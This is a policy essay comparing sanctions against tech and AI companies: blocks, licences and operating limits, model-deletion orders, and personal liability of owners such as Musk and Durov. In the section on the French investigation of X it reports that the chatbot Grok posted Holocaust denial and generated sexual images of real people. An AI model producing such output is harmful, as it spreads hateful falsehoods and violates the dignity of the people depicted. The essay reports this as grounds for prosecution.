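Justice Alexandre de Moraes had ordered X to suspend accounts that he accused of spreading disinformation and attacking Brazil's democratic institutions. X refused, and its fines mounted. On 17 August it announced that it was closing its Brazilian office, and said Moraes had threatened to arrest its representative there. This left X with nobody to receive court orders and too little money in Brazil to cover what it owed. Moraes gave it 24 hours to name a new representative. X let the deadline pass, and on 30 August he ordered internet providers to block X.

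To secure payment of the fines, Moraes also froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, the satellite internet business of Musk's company SpaceX. He treated X and Starlink as parts of one economic group. Starlink protested that it was a separate company with other shareholders. As an internet provider, Starlink also had to block X, but it refused to do so until the court unfroze its accounts. It dropped this refusal on 3 September, the day after a panel of five judges unanimously upheld the block.

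On 13 September the court transferred 18.35 million reais (about $3.3 million) from the two companies to the government, including around 11 million reais from Starlink. The court then unfroze the companies' bank accounts but kept X blocked, because X still had no representative and had not suspended the disputed user accounts.

Five days later X became available again to many Brazilians after a technical change, which the company called inadvertent. Moraes fined X 5 million reais for each day it remained available. Within days X named a representative and told the court that it was suspending the accounts. It then had to pay a further 10.3 million reais, which brought the total to about 28.6 million, or $5.2 million. Moraes lifted the block on 8 October, after 39 days.

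X gave in on every point it had been fighting. The government had already collected most of the money by then, so avoiding the old fines cannot have been its main reason for holding out. Losing one of its largest markets probably mattered more, especially as rivals were benefiting. The social network Bluesky gained more than 2 million users in about a week, most of them Brazilian. But the new daily fine came just before X's concessions, and Moraes had shown that he could collect from Starlink, so the effects of the block and the fines are hard to separate.

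The case offers some encouragement to regulators of AI developers, because the block made compliance more attractive to an owner who had publicly defied the court and could easily afford the fines. But Brazil is a large market for a social network, and the orders concerned a limited set of accounts. A developer ordered to withdraw its best model would give up much more by complying.

### Italy's measures against AI services

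Italy was the first Western country to shut out a major AI chatbot, almost three years before several governments blocked Grok. At the end of March 2023, its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training ChatGPT on personal data and did not check users' ages. In response, OpenAI closed ChatGPT to users in Italy and refunded recent subscribers there.

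The Garante listed the changes it wanted, and OpenAI restored ChatGPT in Italy on 28 April. By then OpenAI had published more information about its use of data, added a form for objecting to training on personal data, and begun asking Italian users to confirm their age. These changes were modest, but the Garante obtained them in four weeks, while the Commission took almost two years just to fine X.

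The speed depended on OpenAI's cooperation, because the Garante had addressed its order to OpenAI, not to internet providers. In January 2025 it issued a similar order against the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which had answered its questions by claiming that it did not operate in Italy and was not subject to European law. The DeepSeek app had disappeared from Italian app stores the day before. In October 2025 the Garante acted against Clothoff, an app that makes fake nude images of real people and belongs to a company in the British Virgin Islands. An order to such a company is weak on its own because the company can ignore it, as it can a fine. Someone else then has to cut off access.

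### How many users get round a block

The usual objection to blocking is that users evade it. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied what happened when ChatGPT became unavailable in Italy. They compared the hourly output of programmers in Italy and other European countries before and after the closure, using data on more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site for sharing code. Italian programmers' output fell by about 50% in the first two working days and then recovered. Over the same period, the use of tools for getting round blocks rose markedly, according to data on Google searches and the anonymity network Tor.

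Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that people had adapted quickly. In a later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, they studied more than 36,000 programmers and found that less experienced Italians briefly produced more and better code after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. If losing ChatGPT helped some programmers, a return to normal output does not prove that they had regained access. Neither paper measured what share of Italian users evaded the block.

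Research on piracy provides better numbers. Brett Danaher, Jonathan Hersh, Michael Smith and Rahul Telang used UK consumers' browsing records to study three rounds of court-ordered blocks. They compared people who had used the blocked sites heavily with people who had used them little or not at all, so that a general change in viewing habits would not distort the result.

In 2012, internet providers blocked one dominant piracy site, The Pirate Bay. Its users moved to other piracy sites or looked for ways round the block, and their use of legal services did not increase. When courts ordered blocks on 19 major sites in 2013, former users of those sites visited paid streaming services about 12% more. After 53 sites were blocked in November 2014, visits to them fell by 90%, and visits to unblocked piracy sites did not increase. Total piracy among the affected users fell by 22%, and their visits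 to paid streaming services rose by 6%.

The Pirate Bay result is therefore a poor argument against blocking in general. Blocking one site fails when people can easily reach a close substitute, but most people give up when many substitutes disappear together and a legal one is cheap. The research centre behind these studies received funding from the film industry, which wanted more blocking, though the 2012 finding did little to support the industry's position.

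For AI, this suggests that blocking a single app that makes nude images would mostly move its users to similar apps. Blocking dozens of these apps and their mirror sites could reduce use considerably. If a leading chatbot were blocked, its users could switch to lawful competitors that are nearly as good.

How much evasion matters also depends on the purpose of the block. If a tenth of users evaded the EU block in the earlier example, it would remove $2.25 billion of the developer's gain instead of $2.5 billion, which would hardly change the developer's decision. But if the purpose is to stop a few dangerous people from using a model, a block that deters 90% of users may fail completely, because those few have the strongest reason to get round it.

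### Models that anyone can download

Blocking works on a hosted service, where users send requests to a model running on the developer's computers. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the files and run the model without the developer. Blocking the developer's website does not affect copies already downloaded, which people can share or run offline.

Ten days before the Garante's order, DeepSeek had released its R1 model under a licence that lets anyone copy, modify and sell it. By the time of the order, American companies were offering R1 on their own servers. If R1 had had a dangerous ability, the order could not have removed it. The order could still protect Italians from having their conversations sent to China, which was the Garante's concern, because someone who runs a copy at home sends DeepSeek nothing.

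Article 93 has the same limitation. The Commission could ask a developer to stop distributing an open-weight model, and European businesses would probably stop offering it. But the developer can only recall copies it can reach, and it usually does not know who has them. A power to restrict the release of such models is therefore much more useful before publication than after it.

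## Licences and limits on what a company may do

Under a licence, a company needs permission to operate, and the penalty for breaking the rules is losing some or all of that permission. If a developer needs a government's approval before it can release a model, that is a licensing system, whatever the government calls it.

The main argument for this approach is that it makes delay hurt the company. A company can carry on as before while it contests a fine, but if it needs permission to grow or continue, it has to satisfy the regulator first and loses business each month it fails to. As with a block, the regulator need not trace assets or calculate the company's gain. It can also take away what an owner indifferent to money cares about, such as the chance to train the world's most powerful model.

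Revoking a licence ends the licensed business. An operating restriction lets the company continue but bars it from growing, offering a certain product or carrying on a certain activity, so existing customers usually keep their service. A deletion order requires the company to destroy a product, typically one it built from something it had no right to use. The company may then build a lawful replacement.

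Revoking a licence belongs at the top of the enforcement pyramid, and regulators seldom do it to a company that millions of people rely on. Limits on what such a company may do are easier to impose, and easier to lift if the regulator was wrong.

### The asset cap on Wells Fargo

In 2016 US regulators found that employees of Wells Fargo, one of the country's four largest banks, had opened accounts without customers' permission in order to meet sales targets. The bank later estimated that there could have been 3.5 million such accounts. The regulators fined it $185 million, less than 1% of its profit that year.

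In February 2018 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, forbade Wells Fargo to grow beyond its size at the end of 2017. *Fed lifts Wells Fargo's asset cap, citing progress from sales scandal* (Schroeder and Anand, 2025) puts that size at $1.95 trillion in assets. The bank could still take deposits and make loans, but once it reached the cap it had to shrink one business to expand another.

To escape the cap, Wells Fargo had to improve its board's oversight and its risk management, and have an outside firm review the improvements. The Federal Reserve also said the bank would have to replace three board members, according to Independent Banker's *Fed lifts growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025). The bank told investors to expect $300 million to $400 million less profit in 2018. The outside review was originally due by the end of September that year, but the cap lasted seven years and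 four months.

By a rough estimate, the limit on Wells Fargo's growth cost the bank $15 billion to $29 billion between the end of 2017 and the end of 2024. Bank of America, a rival of similar size, increased its assets by about 43% over that period. At that rate, Wells Fargo would have added about $840 billion in assets. The estimate assumes that this growth would have been steady and that each extra dollar would have earned between half a cent and one cent a year. It may be too high, because a bank with Wells Fargo's reputation might have grown more slowly than its rival even without the limit. The bank's four best-known penalties for mistreating customers, which it agreed to between 2016 and 2022, came to about $5.9 billion.

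The bank behaved as if the cap mattered. When the Federal Reserve (2025) lifted it in June 2025, citing "substantial progress", the bank's shares surged and Wells Fargo (2025) announced a special award for its employees. The repairs took nearly a decade, and other parts of the 2018 order stayed in force until March 2026, when the Federal Reserve (2026) ended them after a second outside review.

The cap kept pressure on the bank long after the scandal had left the news, which a one-time fine could not have done. But the cap took seven years to produce acceptable controls, and new legal cases against the bank continued to appear. House Financial Services Committee Democrats listed several of these cases in a letter to the Federal Reserve, concluded that a cap was not enough, and called for the bank to be broken up. The cap's effect is also hard to separate from that of the larger fines and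 a new chief executive.

For an AI developer, the closest equivalent would be a limit on new customers, or on the compute used to train its next model, until an outside reviewer approved its safety controls. Suppose the developer with $50 billion of turnover expected to grow by half next year, but a regulator held its revenue at the current level. It would lose $25 billion in sales. If 40% of that would have been profit, the freeze would cancel the $10 billion gain from the breach, whereas the EU's maximum fine would take only $1.5 billion.

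Such a limit would be harder to police than the one on Wells Fargo. Banks already report their assets every quarter under standard accounting rules. AI has no agreed unit of capability, and a developer can improve a model considerably without using more compute to train it.

### China Telecom's lost authorisation

In October 2021, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) voted unanimously to revoke the authorisation of China Telecom Americas, the US subsidiary of a Chinese state-owned company. The subsidiary had carried calls and data in the United States for almost twenty years, and the FCC gave it 60 days to stop.

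The FCC reasoned that the Chinese government could use its control of the company to spy on or disrupt American communications. It also found that the company had broken security promises it made to the US government in 2007. It rejected milder measures because they would have depended on trusting the company to comply. A fine would have been ill-suited, since the ultimate owner was a state that might have paid almost any amount to keep its access.

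The revocation came about 18 months after government agencies recommended it. China Telecom argued it deserved a hearing with live witnesses, but a federal appeals court ruled in December 2022 that the exchange of written evidence had been enough. A regulator can therefore revoke an important licence faster than the European Commission dealt with X's checkmark, and courts may uphold the decision.

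The revocation covered only services that required the authorisation. China Telecom kept other business in the United States, including data centres and internet services, and the US Commerce Department was still investigating that business in 2024. A law that licensed only the public release of AI models would have a similar gap, because a developer that was refused a licence could still use the model internally, for example to design the next one.

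The case also provides little evidence on whether the threat of revocation improves conduct, because much of the FCC's objection concerned who owned the company, which the company could not have changed by behaving better.

### Deleting models and banning products

The two kinds of order most relevant to AI come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. It usually cannot fine a company for a first act of deception, so it has had to find other sanctions.

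In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, whose app stored people's photographs. The FTC alleged that the company had misled some users about its use of face recognition, had used their photographs to develop the technology, and had kept the photographs of people who closed their accounts. Everalbum paid no fine, but it had to delete the photographs and every model it had built with them. A year later WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, paid $1.5 million over an app that had collected children's data without their parents' consent. It also had to destroy any algorithms derived from the data.

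A deletion order takes away what a developer gained by breaking the rules, without a court having to work out its value. If a developer spent $1 billion training a model on data it had no right to use, it loses that investment and the time it needs to train another. But AI companies replace their models so often that an order may arrive when the model is nearly obsolete. Everalbum, by then called Paravision, said it had already released a newer model trained without its app users' photographs.

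Compliance with an order to delete a model is also hard to check, because the files of even a very large model fit on a few hard drives. A company that deletes them still has what its engineers learned. It may also have used the model to produce training data for a later one, and would keep much of the benefit if the order did not cover models trained that way. For open-weight models the order comes too late, as a recall does, because other people have already downloaded copies.

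The FTC's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid combined deletion with a ban. From 2012 to 2020 the company used face recognition in hundreds of shops to identify people it suspected of shoplifting. The system produced thousands of false matches, and employees followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers, including an 11-year-old girl. False matches were more common in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. In December 2023 Rite Aid agreed to stop using face recognition for security for five years and to delete the images and any algorithms it had developed from them.

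Rite Aid was bankrupt at the time and paid no fine. A large fine would have taken money mainly from its other creditors, but the ban on facial recognition restricted the company regardless of what it could pay. Rite Aid closed its last shops in 2025, three years before the ban was due to end, so the case cannot show whether the company would have used the technology more carefully afterwards.

Regulators can ban a company from selling a product altogether or only from selling it to some customers. *Remedies for Tech-Related Harms* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) describes a case of each. Regulators permanently barred a company and an executive from selling software that secretly monitors phones, while an anonymous messaging app may no longer sell to anyone under 18 but kept its adult customers. A similar order could let an AI developer keep its chatbot but forbid it to offer an image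 generator or to serve children.

### Driverless cars under permit

Driverless cars are the clearest example of AI that companies may operate only with a permit. In California, a company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles to run cars without a driver and another from the Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. The DMV said Cruise had at first shown officials only the part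 of the video before the car dragged her. Cruise disputed this.

Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations throughout the United States. Its chief executive resigned in November, and in December it dismissed about a quarter of its staff. The fines came later and were small:

| Authority | Fine |
|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | $1.5 million |
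| US Department of Justice | $500,000 |
| Total | about $2.1 million |

After the suspension, Cruise never again carried passengers in California without a driver. General Motors gave up the robotaxi business in December 2024, having spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, nearly 5,000 times the total fines. The suspension was only one cause of that decision. General Motors also blamed the cost of expansion and growing competition, and the concealment would have damaged Cruise's reputation under any law. But the suspension took effect three weeks after the accident, while the last fine came more than a year after it.

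On 11 November 2026, California took a milder measure against Waymo, Google's sister company, by barring its driverless cars from freeways. Several of the cars had entered a section closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, but Fortune reported that a week later it was still running on city streets, where it gives more than half a million rides a week.

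The freeway bar stopped the activity that had gone wrong and left most of the service running. By Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million miles, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If that is right, suspending the whole service might have led to more injuries, as passengers went back to cars driven by people.

Enforcement in both cases depended on conduct that people could see. Anyone can see a car without a driver, and the police can stop it. A regulator that banned a company from training models above a certain size would need inspectors or reliable data-centre records to know whether the company had obeyed.

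### The missing licence for frontier models

One objection is that AI developers do not hold a licence that a government could revoke. No US law requires approval for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models), and the EU's power to request a model's withdrawal applies to models already on the market.

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues proposed safety standards, registration, and ways to make developers comply, which could include licences to deploy frontier models and perhaps to develop them. They gave three reasons for regulating early: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in wide use, and models can spread quickly. All three weaken any sanction that begins after release. They also warned that a badly balanced system could stifle innovation, and admitted that their definition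 of a frontier model was too imprecise for a law.

OpenAI openly supported licensing powerful models that year, but political opinion later turned against licensing, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would share new models with the government. The order expressly created no compulsory licence, and an analysis in Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created one without an existing or new law to support it.

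Developers have nonetheless had reason to act as if they needed permission. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would, under government pressure, first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). That month the government also used export controls against Anthropic's models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called this approach "the worst version" of a licensing regime. The administration finished its framework in August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as voluntary "in name only".

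Informal permission gives the government some of the power of a licence without the safeguards. Wells Fargo knew which conditions it had to meet, and China Telecom could ask a court to review the FCC's reasons. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that in October it was still unclear which models the framework covered. A developer cannot easily plan to meet a standard it has not seen, or challenge a refusal that the government describes as advice.

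The White House also has an accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company has agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a review by an independent board committee by the end of January. These pledges resemble the Federal Reserve's conditions for Wells Fargo, but they are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The accord also sets no penalty for a developer that receives a bad audit or none, whereas Wells Fargo could not grow until its reviewers had reported.

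The narrower measures depend less on having a frontier licence. Rite Aid held no licence for face recognition, but the FTC alleged a breach of ordinary consumer law and obtained the ban in a settlement. States can also use existing licences. Rohit Chopra, who heads the California agency that oversees many licensed professions, said in November that there is "no AI exception" to the usual licensing requirements in fields such as medicine and banking, according to EconoTimes' *California Agency Considers Court Action Against Companies That Violate State Rules* (2026). A state could therefore act against an AI service that practised medicine without a licence, though this would not stop the developer from training a dangerous model.

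### The American bills of late 2026

Three serious bills on frontier AI were before Congress in early December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who would test models | Control over release |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations | No release without approval |
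| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Independent organisations | The government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to an ordinary licence. As with a new medicine, the developer would have to obtain approval before release, so delay would hurt the developer more than the regulator. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would go further by also applying its tests before a company used a model internally. That would close the gap that China Telecom's data centres illustrate.

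The SAFE AI Act would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, make a developer set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow or on what goes into developing them. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues note would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. These limits are the closest any of the bills comes to the Wells Fargo cap, but CAISI could impose them as a general precaution, before a company had done anything wrong.

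Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately gain emergency power to halt models. An emergency order works only if the developer is technically able to obey it. Ted Lieu's shutdown bill would therefore require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026).

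A licence still needs a penalty for those who ignore it. The SAFE AI Act would include civil penalties for violations, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), but a developer that stood to gain $10 billion could afford a penalty far below that sum. If civil penalties did not stop a company from releasing a model without approval, enforcement would require criminal penalties or a court order that its suppliers would obey.

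Licensing also depends on the skill of the people who grant the licences. An overstretched regulator can either hold up safe models for months or approve models it has barely examined, and developers would press hard for approval.

### Whether licensing protects the leaders

Critics often argue that licensing entrenches established companies, because they can afford the paperwork and newcomers cannot. This is a reason to be suspicious when the largest developers ask for licences, as OpenAI did in 2023. Several contributors to *Frontier AI Regulation* worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, though the paper did not represent their employers' views.

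The usual answer is to exempt smaller companies. The July version of the FRONTIER Act required any developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to publish certain information and report incidents. Heavier duties, including a yearly independent audit, applied to companies with $50 million of revenue and $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, the bill's supporters said this would spare smaller innovators "unnecessary federal red tape".

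These thresholds would spare a typical start-up. Suppose that getting a model approved cost $20 million. For a company that only just met the thresholds, this would be 40% of a year's revenue but only 2% of what it had spent on AI over three years. For the developer with $50 billion of turnover, it would be 0.04% of revenue. The cost would be a larger share of a smaller company's revenue, but it probably would not keep out a challenger that can raise $1 billion. A delay of several months could hurt the challenger more, since its established rivals would be selling approved models in the meantime. A firm deadline for the regulator's decision would reduce that disadvantage.

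The more companies a law exempts, the more likely it is to miss a cheap model that specialises in something dangerous. Training costs tend to fall, and Congress could lower the thresholds as they do, but the law would then burden the smaller companies that the thresholds were meant to protect.

Restrictions on an individual offender affect competition differently from a licence that everyone needs. The asset cap held back one of America's largest banks while its rivals grew, but the suspension of Cruise removed Waymo's main competitor in San Francisco. Only a handful of companies can train the most advanced models, and revoking one company's licence would leave even fewer. This gives a regulator another reason to try a temporary limit first.

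## Holding directors and owners personally liable

Restricting a company's business hurts its customers and staff as well as the person who decided to break the rule. Personal liability penalizes that person with a fine, a ban on running companies, travel restrictions or a prison sentence. The case for it is that an owner who is not deterred by a fine on the company will still fear losing their freedom or position, however rich they are.

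The threat of prison deters an owner more if he is more likely to be imprisoned. If he has no interest in money and a 5% chance of going to prison, he has to dread prison 20 times as much as he wants the gain for the threat to deter him. If the chance is 50%, he has to dread it only twice as much. Hired managers should be easier to deter, because they usually receive only a small part of what the company gains.

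### Who pays a company's fine

Shareholders bear the cost of a company's fine in proportion to the shares they own, but some shares can carry more votes than others. A founder who holds shares with extra votes can make the decision that leads to a fine and leave other shareholders to bear most of the cost.

Anthropic's filing to go public, dated 26 October 2026, describes one such structure. Fortune reported that month that a trust elects a majority of the board, and that its trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. On almost everything else, a single share, which the seven co-founders hold through a company, carries 50.1% of the vote. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing that vote.

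Suppose the founders of a company with this structure owned 10% of its shares. A $1.5 billion fine would cost them $150 million and the other shareholders $1.35 billion. Once the founders had given away 80% of their shares, the same fine would cost them $30 million, but they would have as many votes as before. Public shareholders who objected to the losses could not outvote them. Anthropic's founders might still heed a fine, and the trust could elect directors who disagreed with them.

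Unhappy shareholders can sell, which lowers the share price but leaves the controlling owner in charge. They can also sue the directors on the company's behalf, though companies have found ways to make this harder. In 2025, just after Texas law allowed it, Tesla began requiring shareholders to hold at least 3% of its shares to bring such a case. For a company worth $1 trillion, that is $30 billion of stock.

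### Named managers in British banking

After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators found it hard to punish senior bankers, who could say they had not known about a problem or that a committee had made the decision. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016.

Under the regime, a regulator must approve each senior manager before they take the job, and the bank must file a statement of that person's responsibilities. When the bank breaks a rule, the regulator can look up who was responsible for that area. It can penalise that manager if it proves that they did not take the steps that someone in their position could reasonably be expected to take. Parliament first planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but it moved the burden of proof to the regulator. Firms may not pay these fines for their managers or insure them against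 the cost.

Senior managers whose reckless decisions cause a bank to fail commit a separate crime, which carries a maximum sentence of seven years. Prosecutors appear never to have used it.

The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, evaluated the regime in 2020. Around 95% of the firms it surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour. This is weak evidence, since the firms were describing their own conduct to their own regulator, but lawyers and bankers also often report that managers now keep better records of their decisions and ask more questions about what they are signing.

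The regulators have published few penalties against senior managers. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower, and he kept his job for three more years. The first fine for failing to take reasonable steps came only in April 2023, five years after TSB's move to a new computer system locked many customers out of their accounts. Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, had to pay £81,620, while the bank paid £48.65 million.

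The regime has punished few bankers, so if it changed how they behave, the approval process probably matters more than the punishments, because a manager whom the regulator no longer trusts cannot work at that level anywhere in British banking.

The EU's AI Act has no comparable rule. Such a rule could require a developer to name one person responsible for testing each model before release and another for protecting it from theft. The regulator would then know whom to question after a failure, but it could not threaten to end their careers unless it also approved appointments.

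### Manager offences in the Online Safety Act

Most breaches of the Online Safety Act, such as having no age checks, are not crimes. Managers face prosecution in two main situations.

| The company's offence | Who else may be guilty | Main ways to avoid liability |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring, obstructing or misleading Ofcom when it demands information | A senior manager whom the company has named to Ofcom as responsible for the answer | Having taken all reasonable steps to prevent the offence, or not knowing about being named |
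| Disobeying an instruction in Ofcom's final decision about child sexual abuse material or certain duties to protect children | An officer who agreed to the offence, knowingly allowed it or caused it by neglect | The company had a reasonable excuse, or the officer played no such part |

Disobeying an instruction and the worst information offences, such as knowingly giving Ofcom false answers, each carry a maximum sentence of two years in prison.

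Ofcom does not appear to have prosecuted any manager under these provisions. One obstacle is that it has to choose between a fine and a prosecution for the same failure. When it fined the provider of Xgroovy for not answering a request for information, it gave up the chance to prosecute. The information offence also relies on the company to name a manager, which an anonymous foreign provider is unlikely to do.

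### Bans on running a company

British courts can disqualify an unfit director for two to 15 years, and a director who ignores the ban can go to prison. Roughly a thousand directors are disqualified each year, but most of them ran small companies that had failed. The Competition and Markets Authority can also seek to disqualify a director whose company broke competition law, if the director contributed to the breach or should have known about it. Parliament could write a similar provision into a law on AI.

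In the United States, a court can bar someone who has committed securities fraud from serving as an officer or director of a public company. Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, accepted a ten-year bar in 2018. She also paid $500,000 and gave up her voting control of the company.

The loss of voting control is the part most relevant to a controlling owner, because someone barred from office who keeps a majority of the votes can choose an obedient successor and carry on. But securities law would not help against most breaches of an AI rule, because it applies only if the company also misled investors.

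### Musk's settlement over Tesla

In August 2018 Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that he was considering taking Tesla private and had "funding secured". The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, sued him on 27 September, alleging that this was false, and asked the court to bar him from running any public company.

Musk settled two days later, without admitting or denying the accusation. He and Tesla each paid $20 million. He also gave up the chairmanship for at least three years and agreed that Tesla would approve certain posts before he published them. His payment was about a thousandth of his wealth at the time. He replied "Worth it" a month later when someone on Twitter mentioned the post that had cost him the $20 million.

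Musk followed the terms unevenly. He left the chairmanship, but in February 2019 he posted a production forecast without approval, and the SEC asked a judge to hold him in contempt. They settled by listing the topics that needed approval. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that the SEC had told Tesla that two more of his posts had broken the agreement. Musk later asked the courts to release him from the agreement, and they refused. In a separate case, a jury found in 2023 that he did not owe investors damages over the original posts.

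The threat of being barred from serving as an officer or director of a public company seems to have influenced Musk much more than the fine did, since he had reportedly rejected a settlement just before the SEC sued and accepted one soon after. But Tesla's shares fell by about 14% the day after the lawsuit, and Musk said in 2022 that he had settled because banks would otherwise have stopped lending to the company. He complied with the term that anyone could check, by leaving the chairmanship, but fell short on the one that required daily restraint. Most safety rules for AI developers also depend on daily restraint.

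### The arrest of Pavel Durov

The best evidence that personal liability can change a company's conduct comes from Telegram, a messaging app with about 950 million registered accounts. Its founder and owner, Pavel Durov, had a reputation for ignoring the police. In an April 2024 interview, which Fortune (2024) quoted, he said his "number one priority in life" was his freedom.

French police arrested Pavel Durov, Telegram's chief executive, when his private plane landed near Paris on 24 August 2024, and held him for four days. Judges then charged him with offences that included complicity in distributing child abuse images and in drug trafficking, and forbade him to leave France. He denies the charges.

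Less than a month after the arrest, Telegram changed its terms to say that it would disclose users' details for crimes more broadly. It had previously promised to do so only in terrorism cases, as 404 Media's *Telegram Confirms it Gave U.S. User Data to the Cops* (2024) explains. It also switched off People Nearby, a feature that investigators suspected drug dealers and pimps of using to find customers. In December Durov told the judges that he had realised in custody how serious the allegations were, according to eNCA's *Telegram boss admits 'seriousness' of French allegations*.

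Telegram's own figures for France changed sharply. The table combines figures from Arab News' *Surge in Telegram user data passed to French authorities* (2025), Gizmodo's *After Founder's Arrest, Telegram Began Sharing Info on Thousands More Users* (2025) and a post by the security company Moonlock.

| Period | French requests that Telegram met | Users whose details it disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| January to June 2024 | 10 | 54 |
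| July to September 2024 (arrest on 24 August) | 210 | 632 |
| October to December 2024 | 673 | 1,386 |
| January to March 2025 | 668 | 1,425 |

Durov and his supporters explain Telegram's earlier silence differently, saying that most French and other European requests had gone to the wrong department. If so, the arrest may only have led the police to send their requests to the right one.

But disclosure also rose outside France. 404 Media (2025) reported that Telegram met 900 American requests in 2024, only 14 of them in the first nine months. In the UK, more than 98% of the requests it met that year came in the last quarter. A change of policy can explain these increases, but a French mistake about an address cannot. Police forces may also have sent more requests once they heard that Telegram was answering. Telegram does not say how many requests it refused.

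India was an exception. Telegram had met thousands of Indian requests every quarter since long before the arrest, so it could cooperate with a government when it chose to. Worldwide, it disclosed details of 22,777 users in the first three months of 2025, up from 5,826 a year earlier, according to a Freedom of the Press Foundation newsletter (Shelton, 2025).

French officials who worked on organised crime cases also said that Telegram had become more cooperative, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Telegram's Durov questioned in France over alleged illegal content on app* (2025). The figures on Telegram's cooperation all come from a time when France still restricted Durov's movements, so they cannot show whether it lasted once he was free to travel. France relaxed the travel ban in July 2025 and lifted it that November, according to torre.news' *'Proud to stand alongside Elon Musk'*.

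No court has convicted Durov. KP.UA's *Дурова допитали у Франції вчетверте* reports that judges questioned him for a fourth time in July 2026, for six hours, and that his lawyers said nothing had yet confirmed the charges. Telegram therefore changed because of the arrest and the restrictions that followed, and a trial may never take place. Telegram also gave up fairly little, as X did with its concessions in Brazil and the EU. Answering the police takes staff and disappoints some users, but Telegram kept its main product.

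### The French investigation of X and Musk

Johanna Brousse, the Paris prosecutor whose inquiry led to Durov's arrest, also runs the section investigating X. The X investigation opened in January 2025, after complaints that the company had manipulated its algorithm. It later grew to cover Holocaust denial posted by Grok, the chatbot built by Musk's company xAI, and sexual images Grok made of real people.

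On 3 February 2026 French police searched X's Paris office. The Paris prosecutor's office (2026) summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's chief executive until July 2025, to voluntary interviews on 20 April as X's managers "in fact and in law". Prosecutors can use the "in fact" category to pursue a controlling owner who runs a company without holding the formal title.

Prosecutors said their aim was compliance and that the interviews would let the two explain themselves and describe any planned changes, according to CP24's *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk over allegations of child abuse images* (2026). X called the allegations "baseless" and the search "staged", and Musk called it a "political attack", according to Hendrix's *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* (2026).

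Neither Musk nor Yaccarino came. The US Justice Department had already refused to help, accusing France in a letter of trying to regulate an American business through prosecution. On 7 May the Paris prosecutor's office (2026) announced that it had handed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, the stage before a possible trial. If Musk and Yaccarino did not answer a new summons, the judges could place them under formal investigation by issuing a warrant.

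In late August, Brousse was still calling for a formal investigation of Musk, and the judges had not announced one. Brousse made the call in a book that *Elon Musk* (Noude, 2026) described shortly before its publication.

Any effect on X is hard to find so far. The company announced limits on Grok's images in January, before the search, under pressure from several governments. Musk still runs his businesses from the United States and can easily avoid France. A warrant would restrict him more, because France could ask every other EU country to arrest him, and he would have to weigh that risk before each trip.

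### Defendants who stay away

Durov and Musk faced the same prosecutor with opposite results, and the main difference is that Durov landed in France. Personal liability has the same weakness as a fine, because a regulator has to reach the person just as it has to reach the company's assets.

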